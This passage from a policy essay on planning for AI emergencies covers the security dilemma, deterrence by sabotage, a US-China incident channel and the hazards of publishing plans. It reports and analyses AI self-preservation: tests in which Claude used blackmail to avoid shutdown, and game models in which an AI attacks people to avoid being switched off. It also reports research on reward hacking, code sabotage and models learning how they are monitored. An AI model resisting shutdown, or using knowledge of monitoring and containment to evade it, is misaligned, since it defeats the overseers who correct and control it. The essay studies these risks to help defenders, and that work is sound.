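Baines and colleagues also found that documents had much less effect when reinforcement learning replaced ordinary practice examples. In one model, the advantage from the charter documents shrank from 34 percentage points to 8. They acknowledge that the large developers may use better methods than those in the study.

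Other work also suggests that stories alone can't prevent misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, in the hope that learning to cheat wouldn't make the model worse in other ways. It still did. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages it, and such cheating is closer to the problem in July than blackmail is. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models still misbehave in other ways when they act as agents, including by sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

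Changing what developers reward may do more to improve AI systems' behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour across dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered.

### What planners should do about it

None of these experiments trained a model on a real contingency plan. Like the bad examples, a plan describes AI systems doing terrible things, but most of it is about how people would respond. A single plan would probably have a tiny effect, which may not even be harmful, so it would hardly change the result of the break-even inequality.

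This makes self-fulfilling misalignment a poor reason to write less. Turner said that public discussion would have a downside if the effect were strong and most developers ignored it, so his view depends partly on what developers do. Anthropic now adds good examples to its training data and OpenAI has tested doing so, but a developer that does neither could still train on every published plan. Martin Randall, another of Turner's readers, argued that silence would help only if unfiltered human writing were safe to train on without its stories about misaligned AI. Even then, the silence would have had to begin before *2001* came out.

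Planners could add good examples to their plans. Many of Tice and colleagues' most useful documents showed an AI system considering a harmful action and deciding against it. A plan could similarly follow each scenario with an account of what a well-behaved system would have done, such as reporting the security flaw it found and accepting a shutdown. This would add only a few paragraphs, but one plan's examples, good or bad, are a tiny share of a model's training data. Developers can add millions of documents with good examples and choose when the model sees them, so most of this work falls to them.

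Keeping plans out of training data makes more sense, mainly because a model could learn from them how people monitor it. Tice and colleagues warn that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help it work out when it is being observed. They think filtering out such material may still be worthwhile, even though good examples do more than filtering to improve a model's character. A plan's warning signs and containment steps belong in the same category. They could also help human attackers, but a model could use them on its own.

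A planner can leave those parts unpublished, or publish them on a site marked off-limits to web crawlers, although some crawlers will collect them anyway. Developers can also exclude a known list of plans from training data much more easily than they can filter out all writing about AI. They wouldn't lose much, because a response team can give an AI assistant the plan during the emergency.

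## Whether preparations push rivals into acting first

A foreign government can react to a contingency plan it has never read, because rumours and rehearsals are enough to make it suspicious. If it hears that a rival is practising how to shut down data centres, it has to guess whether the rival is preparing for an accident or an attack.

The risk that preparations will push rivals into acting first is part of the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. The economist Thomas Schelling later illustrated the fear behind it with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

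### A game with two nervous players

A simple game shows when this fear leads to violence. Two countries each choose between restraint and striking first. The table gives one country's payoff for each combination of choices, and higher numbers are better.

| The country's choice | Rival shows restraint | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Strike | 3 | 1 |

Peace is the best result for both countries, worth 4 to each. But a country that is sure its rival will strike does better by striking too, because it then gets 1 instead of 0. Let *q* be the country's estimate of the chance that its rival will strike. Restraint is then worth 4(1 − *q*) on average, and striking is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, so restraint is better as long as *q* is below 1/2. Two countries that both prefer peace can therefore go to war if each thinks the other is more likely than not to attack.

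Suppose one country prepares a better attack, which raises its payoff for striking first from 3 to 3.5. Restraint is now its better choice only while *q* is below 1/3, so a smaller scare could lead it to attack. Its rival can work this out, and so has more reason to strike first. If the country instead builds defences that make a surprise attack less damaging, raising its payoff as the victim from 0 to 0.5, the threshold rises to 2/3. It can then hold back during a worse scare, and its rival has less reason to fear an attack.

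In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is mild when countries can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and when defending is easier than attacking. The difficulty is that the same measure can serve both purposes. In general, restraint is the better choice while *q* is below

(*R* − *F*) / ((*R* − *F*) + (*B* − *V*))

where *R* is the payoff for mutual restraint, *F* for striking first, *B* for both striking and *V* for being the victim. Suppose a measure makes every kind of war half a point less terrible for the country that has it. Then *F* is 3.5, *B* is 1.5 and *V* is 0.5, and the threshold falls to 1/3, exactly as it did when the country prepared a better attack. A protective measure calms the situation only if it helps the victim of a surprise attack enough to make up for any help it gives an attacker.

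The game also assumes that striking first is worth less than peace. If it were worth 5, each country would do best to strike whatever the other did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance is useless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes work in which Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, argue that the race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. They reason that a race makes a great-power war and a loss of control more likely, so a rational state would prefer that nobody raced. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world at little risk will disagree, and will see less point in reassuring rivals.

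### Fallout shelters

Governments have argued about protective preparation before, over shelters and evacuation plans meant to save civilians in a nuclear war. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, made the best-known case for civil defence in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He thought a country could recover from some nuclear wars sooner than others, though people treated them all as equally final. He estimated that the American economy would need about 10 years to recover from a war that killed 20 million people and about 50 years from one that killed 80 million, and he thought preparation could decide which of these happened.

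Kahn also thought the United States could make its nuclear threats more convincing if it was able to evacuate its cities. It had promised to defend Western Europe, by using nuclear weapons first if necessary, but he thought this promise was hard to believe while Soviet retaliation could kill most Americans. So by his own account, shelters and evacuation plans would improve the outcome for a country that struck first as well as for one that was attacked.

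Kahn's critics argued that civil defence would make leaders more willing to risk a war, and that Moscow could take an evacuation of American cities for the first step of an attack. Some objected to planning for nuclear war at all, and a reviewer in *Scientific American* called his book "a moral tract on mass murder". Kahn answered that refusing to think about nuclear war would not make it less likely.

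In the 1970s the two countries' positions were reversed. The Soviet Union had the larger civil defence programme, and some Americans, including the former arms-control negotiator Paul Nitze, took it as evidence that Soviet leaders believed they could fight a nuclear war and survive. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1978 that the programme would not embolden Soviet leaders to risk a nuclear attack. So civil defence did alarm a rival, as Kahn's critics had feared, though the people it alarmed most already distrusted the Soviet Union.

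Switzerland built shelters for nearly its whole population and alarmed nobody, because it had no nuclear weapons. Rivals evidently judge a country's protective measures by its other capabilities.

The United States and the Soviet Union came to accept the critics' argument in the case of missile defence. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, they agreed to limit such defences because a country that could stop retaliation could attack more safely. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the threat of mutual destruction ultimately led both countries to reduce the role of pre-emption in their war plans. Limiting defences also left both populations exposed to a missile launched by mistake.

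Most measures in an AI contingency plan, such as offline hospital records, are closer to Swiss shelters than to missile defences because they don't help a country attack its neighbours. But the United States and China are the countries best able to attack each other's computer systems, so each may feel threatened when the other takes measures that would look harmless in Switzerland.

### Able Archer

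In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which officers practised the procedures for ordering a nuclear attack. It consisted mainly of messages between headquarters, but tensions were already high. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in West Germany. Since 1981, Soviet intelligence had also been running an operation to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack.

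During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the general in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response.

The historian Nate Jones and the writer Taylor Downing think the exercise nearly caused a nuclear war. They base much of their case on a secret review that a presidential advisory board completed in 1990 and the government released in 2015. The board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", meaning that he was right without knowing how frightened the Soviets might be.

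Vojtech Mastny and Simon Miles doubt this. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Miles drew on archives from the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies. He argued that Soviet intelligence knew NATO's exercises well, that the operation to detect a surprise attack barely worked in 1983, and that Soviet leaders did not believe an attack was coming. A 1984 American intelligence estimate also found that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war.

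In terms of the game, the historians disagree about how high *q* was in Moscow. The sceptics seem to have better evidence about what Soviet leaders believed, but much of those leaders' record is still closed, and the alert shows that at least some commanders took precautions. Even a small rise in *q* matters when the result could be nuclear war.

Most people who want AI contingency plans also want drills, and some drills could alarm rivals. An exercise in which American officials practise disabling computers abroad would look much like preparation for a cyberattack. Advance notice is an easy remedy. A week after the Able Archer exercise, Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that somebody ought to tell them nobody intended it. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before major strategic exercises. Governments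 could do the same for large AI drills, without revealing what they were practising.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to deter governments from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. It argues that great powers would sabotage a rival's project before it finished, because the country that built superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. A government that knows this has little reason to start such a project.

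They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred the nuclear powers from attacking each other. They claim it already describes the position of the United States and China. The threats escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. The most severe are against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

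Several of their recommendations are meant to keep this from turning into a war. Governments should tell each other the steps of escalation in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the beginning of something larger. They should build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them so that nobody attacks one that only runs ordinary AI services.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't want governments to fortify data centres, and they cite the treaty limiting missile defences as their model. They estimate that burying a very large data centre would take years longer than building it above ground and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They also warn that rumours of such a project could convince a rival that a bid for monopoly was coming. Their position makes some ordinary resilience measures provocative, because a government that hardens its data centres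 against terrorists or escaped AI agents would struggle to prove that it had no other purpose.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike has a chance π of destroying the enemy's weapons and otherwise brings retaliation that does damage *D*. If the cost of mounting the attack is ignored, striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

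(1 − π)*D* / π

With even odds of success, the prize has to be worth more than the damage, and with a one-in-ten chance, more than nine times the damage. More destructive weapons therefore make both sides more cautious. In the same paper's model of a race to build AI, the damage, *D*, drops out of the calculation, because a country that waits is no safer if its rival builds the dangerous system instead.

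That result depends on the rival carrying on regardless, which MAIM is supposed to prevent. The threat of sabotage would give a racing country something to lose, much as the threat of retaliation does in the nuclear case. But this works only if each government believes the others would act in time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that this would be true of everyone who matters, because there is always somebody who "doesn't get the word". They also expect better chips and algorithms to make any such standoff temporary. A state that wants to stay competitive would also need AI systems that strongly favour it and monitor its rivals, which might encourage those systems to seek power for themselves.

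Detection is another problem. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way analysts count missiles. Two countries could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. A government could also enter a crisis without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its systems. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to act.

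Hendrycks and colleagues want states to expand their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that they don't have to use missiles. This would make a sabotage campaign less bloody but going first more tempting, which is the change from 3 to 3.5 in the game. They also propose that governments explain their thresholds and allow inspections, which lowers *q*. Governments could do this without expanding their ability to launch cyberattacks, although Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would allow inspections only under the threat of sabotage.

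In the proposal's defence, states may threaten one another's AI projects whether or not anybody recommends it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers such a standoff a possible default, and notes that countries have often sabotaged rivals' military technology. The standoff could remain stable because each country polices itself, or it could escalate one attack at a time. Experts disagree widely about how likely an attack would be. Patell and Guest (2026) observe in *Demonstrating Restraint* that Hendrycks and colleagues are at one extreme on the chance of a preventive war over AI, and Burdette and colleagues at RAND are at the other.

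### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A warning system is the mildest preparation two rivals can make together, and the July attack on Hugging Face shows why they might need one. American AI agents broke into the company, which couldn't tell who was behind them. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the United States government had attacked China.

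Four days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's summit in September 2026, ABC News reported in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) that the United States wanted the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. After the summit, both governments announced a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from the two announcements that don't define an incident and are almost identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government writes "AI".

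Agreeing on that definition is the main difficulty. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The two thresholds differ widely, and the Hugging Face attack would have met only Triolo's.

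In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still said the two countries were establishing the channel. He also hoped they would share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article quoting his speech from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

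Three days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent then said the two leaders had agreed that a human should be involved in every major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

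The channel has survived a serious dispute over chips, which is encouraging, but it has not yet been shown to work in an emergency. In the game, a country that plans to attack gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 1 if the rival strikes too, so it has good reason to send a reassuring message. A rival that knows this may ignore the message. The channel will therefore be most useful when the other side can check what it hears, for instance when a message identifies the AI system responsible and explains how to block it.

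Patell and Guest look for promises that a government with hostile intentions would find harder to fake. The rival they consider fears that the United States will use powerful AI to destroy it as an independent state. The American government could publicly promise not to do this, and it would lose some of its reputation if it broke its word. It could also have respect for other countries' sovereignty written into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave.

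They see two problems with such promises. A cost that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Governments also change, so a promise from one president is weak evidence of what the next will do. They think these measures would probably not be enough if a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and meant to use it. But a real rival would be unsure on both points, and the promises only have to keep its fear below the level at which it would attack. In the game, lowering *q* from 55 to 45 per cent prevents a war.

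A company's plan to stop its competitors could alarm a foreign government as well as other companies, which adds to Critch's worry about pivotal acts. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

### When the alarmed party is an AI system

An AI system that can plan might also react to preparations against it. Gruetzemacher expects credible readiness to deter such a system from attempting a takeover, because it would be less certain of success against a society that could withstand an attack and contain it.

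In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, consider a powerful AI system that has its own goals and that people are free to switch off or retrain. If people do either, the system will achieve none of its goals, so it has a reason to disable people first. People can see this, which gives them a reason to shut it down before it acts. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does.

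They would escape it by giving such systems legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue. A system that could trade with people would have something to lose from a war. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a similar game. Conflict is the only stable outcome once the AI system would lose nothing by confronting people, and a system that is certain people will shut it down may act immediately.

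The first game helps show where the two views differ. Suppose one player is the AI system, and *q* is its estimate of the chance that people will shut it down. It gets 4 if people leave it running, 3 if it attacks first, 0 if it accepts a shutdown and 1 if it resists one. Better defences make an attack less likely to succeed. If they reduce the payoff for attacking first from 3 to 2, the system will attack only when *q* exceeds 2/3, rather than 1/2. This is the effect Gruetzemacher has in mind.

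But an emergency plan may also convince the system that a shutdown is coming. If the system is nearly certain of this (*q* is close to 1), even a slim chance of resisting successfully is better than none. Preparation can then deter it only if resistance would gain it nothing. Gruetzemacher partly concedes this when he writes that systems that know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks.

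Planners can therefore apply the distinction between offensive and protective preparation to AI systems too. Gruetzemacher suggests robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation, and power stations that people can shut down by hand whatever the software does. These make a takeover harder without threatening a system that isn't attempting one. However, a plan to delete every copy of a model at the first ambiguous warning gives a system with goals of its own a reason to resist, even if it would not otherwise have attacked.

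Developers can also make a shutdown less final. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. In the game, preserving a model would raise its payoff for accepting a shutdown above 0, which would raise the threshold just as protecting a country against surprise attack does.

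Deterrence also requires the AI system to know about the preparations, while containment works better if the system doesn't know the details. A government could disclose that emergency measures exist but keep secret how they work, though a system might then underestimate them.

The evidence for all of this is theoretical. The theoretical models assume that an AI system has stable goals, estimates probabilities sensibly and acts on the result, but current systems may not reliably meet any of these assumptions. The experiment in which Claude sometimes used blackmail to avoid a shutdown shows that the threat of replacement can provoke an AI system, but Anthropic did not design it to test whether stronger defences would have deterred the system.

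*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested how language models respond to credible threats by having them play the leaders of nuclear powers. Two copies of Claude made the most believable threats of any pair. They used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh, among the fastest results in the tournament. Each believed the other's threats and escalated anyway. A model playing a president may behave quite differently from one that faces a shutdown itself, but the result is a reason not to assume that a credible threat will make an AI system back down.

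## What a published plan or warning gives away

A government that announces an emergency exercise to calm its rivals also informs anyone else paying attention. Most of what it reveals, such as the date, is harmless, but some details could help an attacker, such as which systems officials found hardest to defend.

### Detail, idea and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the risks that come from spreading true information. Three kinds matter most for disaster plans.

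A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable reader can work out the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, and he adds that learning that something is possible can encourage others to try it. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. An attacker has many ways to do harm and doesn't know which are the most promising, so experts who keep discussing how to defend against one kind of attack help him narrow the options.

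A contingency plan could create data, idea and attention hazards. It might list power stations with outdated controls (data), describe a kind of attack that few people had thought of (idea), or spend half its pages on one danger and so reveal where the government feels weakest (attention). People often defend a publication by saying that the material is already on the internet, which addresses the worry about data but not the one about attention. Bostrom points out that the better defenders are at identifying their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. A vague plan reveals less, but it also prevents less of the loss.

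Bostrom catalogues these hazards but doesn't estimate how common or serious they are. He also warns that clumsy attempts at secrecy often backfire. An attacker who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude that it is a good one. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### The al-Qaeda memo

The best evidence that a warning can attract an attacker is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, sent to Muhammad Atef, its military chief, on 15 April 1999. Pita and Gunaratna (2009) quote it in *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri wrote of biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" by saying repeatedly how easy they were to make. The message was on a computer that a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought in Kabul after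 the American invasion of Afghanistan. The seller said the computer had been stolen from Atef's office.

This evidence is unusually direct, because attackers rarely write down where they got an idea. Pita and Gunaratna think al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, then the American defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the people there.

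A rival explanation comes from George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time. He wrote that al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 1998, the year before the memo, Osama bin Laden also called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. Al-Qaeda was probably looking for such weapons anyway, and the warnings may have mainly affected which kind it chose.

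Little came of the interest. The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought hiring a specialist would be quickest, but the Pakistani microbiologist he found couldn't obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree. Al-Qaeda abandoned its laboratory in Kandahar when the Americans and their allies invaded in October 2001, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

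Accounts differ on how far al-Qaeda's programme had got. The WMD Commission's *Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan*, part of a 2005 report to the American president, concluded that the programme was more advanced than intelligence analysts had thought before the war. But the commission doubted some of the reports it relied on and agreed with the analysts that al-Qaeda had only a limited ability to cause mass casualties. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, goes further. According to the Deccan Herald, he says al-Qaeda had obtained a laboratory and deadly strains before September 2001 but had apparently not turned them into a weapon. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center adds that al-Zawahiri later cancelled an attack on the New York subway in favour of "something better", so the lack of an attack doesn't prove that al-Qaeda wasn't ambitious.

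The memo is therefore good evidence for the attention hazard, but the rest of the story suggests the hazard is limited. Al-Zawahiri had found references to published scientific work but lacked skilled people with access to the right materials. The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, if the FBI identified him correctly, had both the skill and the access, and didn't need a warning to give him the idea.

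Cohen's claim greatly exaggerated how easy such an attack would be. A false claim isn't an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, but this one may have done more harm than an accurate one by making a terrible weapon look easy for an enemy to get. It may also have misled al-Qaeda into thinking that a few thousand dollars would be enough. People who write AI disaster scenarios are similarly tempted to make the attack look easy, because that makes preparation seem more urgent. They would do better to include the difficulties. Al-Qaeda's failure is less reassuring now than it was in 2005, because an AI system might supply some of the expertise that al-Zawahiri couldn't recruit.

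### Software flaws

Security researchers decide every day what to publish about dangerous flaws, so there is much better evidence about software than about terrorism. Most now practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's maker about a flaw privately, giving it a set time to write a fix, and then publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker meets that deadline, the team usually holds back the technical details for another 30 days while users install the fix.

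Studies support both delaying publication and setting a deadline for it. Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham (2015) compared software flaws that researchers disclosed to everyone at once with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that reached more of the possible targets, although the total volume of attacks was about the same. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș (2012) studied flaws that attackers were already using before anyone published them. Attacks increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000 after publication.

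But Bilge and Dumitraș also found that attackers had been using these flaws for an average of 312 days before the public knew about them, so secrecy had protected the attackers as well as the users. Publication also pushes companies to repair flaws. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found that once a flaw was public, the software's maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment.

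Releasing a fix for a software flaw can alert attackers to the flaw. In an earlier study that used decoy computers to record attacks, Arora and colleagues (2006) found that releasing a fix for an unpublished flaw caused a spike in attacks on it, presumably because the fix showed attackers where to look. Anyone slow to install the fix was then in more danger than before.

An emergency plan that lists weak points in a power grid is a little like a report on an unrepaired flaw. But a grid can take years to fix, so a 90-day disclosure deadline would make the weakness public before it was repaired. Planners could keep the list secret until the repairs are finished, but then nobody outside would be pressing for them. Somebody with access to the list, such as an auditor or a parliamentary committee, would have to do that instead.

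### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which don't yet exist. These would be synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could evade many of the body's immune defences and harm animals, plants and the wider environment. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that somebody might be able to build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. Some of the 38 had spent years working towards the technology.

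The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria defended speaking out largely on the basis of timing. Creating the bacteria would take large investments and major technical advances, so nobody could misuse the warning soon, and there was still time to prevent the danger. *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), a release from the J. Craig Venter Institute, says that scientists had also begun early work toward creating them. Without a warning, those scientists would have continued without knowing the risk.

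The argument for warning publicly about mirror bacteria is strong, and it differs from the one for coordinated disclosure. A software flaw usually has one maker who can repair it, so a private message is enough. Nobody can repair mirror bacteria in advance. Preventing them depends on the biologists who might make them, the bodies that fund the work and the governments that regulate it, and a private message can't reach them all. The group that gave the warning called for a broad discussion, and universities and institutes planned meetings where other scientists could scrutinise the findings.

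Still, the group took a risk. Alongside the article, it published a long technical report on how feasible mirror bacteria are, as well as how dangerous they would be. The group also can't withdraw the warning. If the technology becomes much easier in 20 years and no controls are in place, someone looking for a weapon will be able to learn where to look from a paper by eminent scientists. The scientists were in effect betting that the warning would lead to restrictions before it prompted an attempt to make the bacteria, and that bet would have been much worse if the technology had been a year away.

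Warnings about AI fall somewhere between these cases. Abilities that looked distant can arrive within a year or two, which leaves less time for restrictions to take effect. But the developers who most need a warning about loss of control are few enough that a government could meet with all of them at once.

### A model released only to defenders

Anthropic tried something close to coordinated disclosure for a whole AI system in April 2026. It judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. Instead, its Project Glasswing gave access to selected technology companies and to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, and it withheld the details of those not yet repaired.

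The restriction protected the details, but by explaining why it was withholding the model, Anthropic told attackers and rival developers that an AI system could now do this work. Anthropic could hardly have avoided this, because defenders outside the programme also needed to know that they should repair their systems faster. Other developers would probably have discovered this capability themselves soon.

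The value of such a head start depends on how quickly defenders repair the flaws they find. If a comparable model is six months away and a typical repair takes two months, most users will be safe before it arrives. If the flaws are in hospital equipment that nobody updates for years, the head start achieves little. A restricted release also helps only the defenders approved to use the model. Hugging Face's trouble with guardrails in July shows that an organisation may need a capable model before anyone has thought to approve that organisation for access.

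Outsiders also had to rely heavily on Anthropic's account of what the model could do. Some scepticism is reasonable, because a company gains attention by announcing that its product is too dangerous to sell, but outsiders can check the fixes that the partners publish.

### Ten people who could each publish

Disclosure rarely depends on one person's judgment. If ten researchers have noticed the same weakness, it becomes public as soon as one of them publishes it.

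Suppose that publishing would in fact do more harm than good, and that each of the ten has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore 65 per cent. In general, with *N* people who each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

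With 20 people the chance rises to 88 per cent. To bring the risk for a group of ten back down to 10 per cent, each person would have to cut their own chance of error to about 1 per cent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when all ten are careful and want what is best for everyone, because the most optimistic one decides. Their real-world example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each chose to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear policy.

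Here the curse leads only to too much publishing. If publishing would do good, and each of the ten has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly holding back, somebody will almost certainly publish. A field with many possible publishers will therefore release nearly everything it should and a good deal that it shouldn't. If any one person can block publication, as when every department has to approve a government report, too little gets published.

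Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People who know of the same hazard can share their reasons and try to agree, though sometimes they disagree about whether to share the information at all. Somebody who can't consult the others can consider what it would mean if everyone else had decided to stay silent, and require a larger expected benefit before publishing. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should publish whenever the benefit looks greater than zero, but each person in a group of four should wait until it looks larger than the typical error in judging it.

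The 65 per cent figure depends on the ten making their mistakes independently. People in the same field read the same papers and talk to each other, so they will often be wrong together. If they were always wrong together, the risk would stay at 10 per cent however many there were. Agreement can also be misleading. The 38 scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had clearly discussed it among themselves, but a colleague who thought the warning unwise would presumably not have signed it.

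*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, raises the more basic objection that history doesn't clearly support Bostrom and colleagues' principle, as they themselves concede. Many people who acted without their peers' approval turned out to be right. This is a good reason not to treat the principle as a general rule for life. It is a weaker reason to ignore it when publishing details of a weakness, because publication can't be undone, while someone who waits by mistake can usually still publish the following month.

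### What secrecy costs

Fewer people can criticize a secret plan. An engineer who has never seen it can't point out that the shutdown procedure needs a telephone network that would be down during the disaster, and the public can't object to emergency powers it has never heard of. The people who have to carry out the plan may not know it exists.

The hunt for al-Qaeda's weapons is some evidence that secrecy hurts defenders. The WMD Commission found that experts on weapons, terrorism and Afghanistan had often not worked together, partly because of barriers to sharing information. They reached conflicting assessments and didn't properly test each other's assumptions. One official told the commission that the intelligence agencies had "entirely missed" the size of the biological programme. As the commission also said, better sources inside al-Qaeda would have helped more than better sharing.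 But secrecy rules still helped keep the analysts from working together, even though they were all on the same side and mostly in the same government.

The break-even formula for planning can be adapted to publication. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent, a secret plan would avert 10 per cent of the loss, and publishing the plan would attract enough criticism and practice to raise that to 20 per cent. Publication then reduces the expected loss as long as it raises the chance of disaster by less than 0.625 percentage points, an eighth of the original chance. If attackers who had read the plan could evade it completely, the limit would be half a percentage point. So even when publication would improve a plan a good deal, that doesn't justify giving an attacker much help. But publishing most of a plan's contents, such as who chairs the emergency committee, seems unlikely to raise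 the chance of disaster by anything close to an eighth.

A plan that many people must follow is also hard to keep secret. Thousands of hospital managers, network engineers and police officers might need to know their part in responding to a large AI incident, and one of them will probably leak it. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about the system except the key. A good contingency plan would likewise work even if attackers knew details such as who is in charge.

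### Publishing part of a plan

Governments usually compromise by publishing an outline of the plan and restricting its annexes. The outline covers who is in charge, what legal powers they have and how companies should report an incident. The annexes contain the lists of vulnerable systems and the technical steps for containment.

The WMD Commission published one version of its report and kept a longer one classified, explaining that the full text could help al-Qaeda and other adversaries evade American intelligence. In the public version it called the most worrying pathogen "Agent X". Readers could easily guess that this meant anthrax, which al-Qaeda was already known to have pursued, so the code name probably protected the source of the information better than the information itself. Anyone who redacts a plan needs to check what a knowledgeable reader could work out from the rest.

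Mistakes in a restricted annex, like those in a secret plan, can go unnoticed if only the office that wrote it reads it. A government can reduce this risk by giving outside specialists security clearance and asking them to look for flaws, or by rehearsing the annex with the companies that would have to carry it out. These reviewers will be fewer and less varied than the public, but they are more likely to know where a power grid is weak.

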